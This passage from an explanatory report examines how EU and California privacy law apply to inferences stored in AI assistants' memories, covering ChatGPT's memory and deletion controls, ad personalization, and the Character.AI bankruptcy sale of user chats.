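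In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an accountancy exam were the candidate's personal data, because the term covers assessments as well as facts. An assistant's notes about a user would seem to qualify for the same reason. The boundary isn't completely clear, since the court had held in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigrant's file was not personal data, although the facts in the file were. A company might argue that some of a model's intermediate reasoning about a user resembles that analysis, but the argument would be hard to make for a stored conclusion such as "User is vegetarian".

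On this reading, the GDPR covers far more of ChatGPT's memory than Dash and colleagues report. They found personal data in 28 per cent of memories, apparently because GPT-4o looked for names and other identifying details. But a memory such as "User has been feeling lonely" is stored in a particular user's account, so it relates to an identifiable person even without a name.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase what is wrong. Article 15 gives people access to their data, which in principle includes anything a memory page leaves out. Article 16 gives them the right to have inaccurate data corrected.

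These rights are harder to apply to a guess. In Nowak, the court held that accuracy depends on what the data are for. An exam candidate can't demand corrections to wrong answers, because the answers accurately record what the candidate knew that day. In guidelines on profiling finalized in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that people can challenge a profile as well as the data behind it. But in one of their examples, a computer places a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease, and the profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never becomes ill, because it gave only a probability. The patient can still add a statement to the record.

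Ruth would therefore have a strong case that "User is vegetarian" is inaccurate and a weaker one against "User may be vegetarian", even though either note could lead the model to suggest a mushroom risotto. Marking entries as inferred, as *The Personalization Mirage* recommends, shows which ones are guesses but may make them harder to challenge as inaccurate.

Inferences about sensitive matters get stronger protection. Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids processing data that reveal, for example, someone's religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the article also covers data that reveal these things indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law on publishing officials' declarations of interests. A declaration that named a partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning,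 a note that a user keeps kosher could be sensitive data about religion, even though it looks like a food preference.

California's Consumer Privacy Act is more explicit: its definition of personal information includes inferences drawn from other data to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general issued an opinion that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see the inferences it has generated internally. Since 2023 they have also been able to request corrections. The right to deletion is narrower because it applies to information that a business collected from the consumer. A business could argue that it didn't collect its inferences from anyone, so Californians might not be able to have them deleted.

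### Current controls and advertising

Companies' own controls have a more immediate effect than these rights, since few people will make a legal request about a recipe. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can type a correction into the memory summary, and some answers list the past chats, files or emails that contributed to them. The list may be incomplete, but it gives Ruth a better chance of finding what led to the risotto.

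Removing a detail takes more work than correcting it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to a detail less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove a detail completely, a user has to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete every chat and file that contains it, and disconnect any app, such as Gmail, that holds it. OpenAI may then keep a log of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, so turning it on again can bring the same information back.

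Memory also has effects outside the conversation. ChatGPT may use it to word a web search, and OpenAI gives the example of using dietary preferences to refine a search for restaurants. If Ruth asked for somewhere to eat on her birthday, the false note could remove most restaurants from the results.

Conversations can also be used to choose ads. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the company began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. Any ad can be based on the current conversation, and if a user has personalized ads turned on, also on past chats and memory. Users can switch off personalization separately, and it was not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version in which users are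 asked to opt in to personalization.

According to OpenAI, advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and not chats, memories or names. This removes much of what people in the study by Monteiro and colleagues feared, since the inference stays with the company they chose. But a person who clicks on an ad arrives at the advertiser's website, and if the advertiser aimed the ad at people with a particular interest, it could guess that the visitor shares it. OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about health and politics. That rule governs where an ad appears, not whether something learned in a sensitive conversation can influence an ad shown elsewhere.

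Wrong inferences matter less in advertising than in most uses, because an ad for tofu does Ruth no harm. But a company that earns money from profiles has a reason to infer more about each user, which increases the user's exposure even if the company makes no more mistakes.

### When the company changes hands

Conversations that users entrust to one company may end up with another. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters and companions, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its business up for sale. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that 42 state attorneys general opposed the plan and that the opening offer placed no privacy limits on the buyer. The attorneys general argued that the company had promised never to sell users' data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users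 they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The company maintained that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

On 2 December, Character.ai named the winning bidder in its bankruptcy auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). User data will move to the buyer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The deal covers 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It still needs a court's approval.

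California's right to opt out of data sales would not prevent a transfer like this one. The law doesn't count it as a sale when personal information passes to a new owner in a merger or bankruptcy, provided the new owner continues to follow the law. The participants who wanted to approve each transfer of an inference to another company were asking for more than the law gives them.
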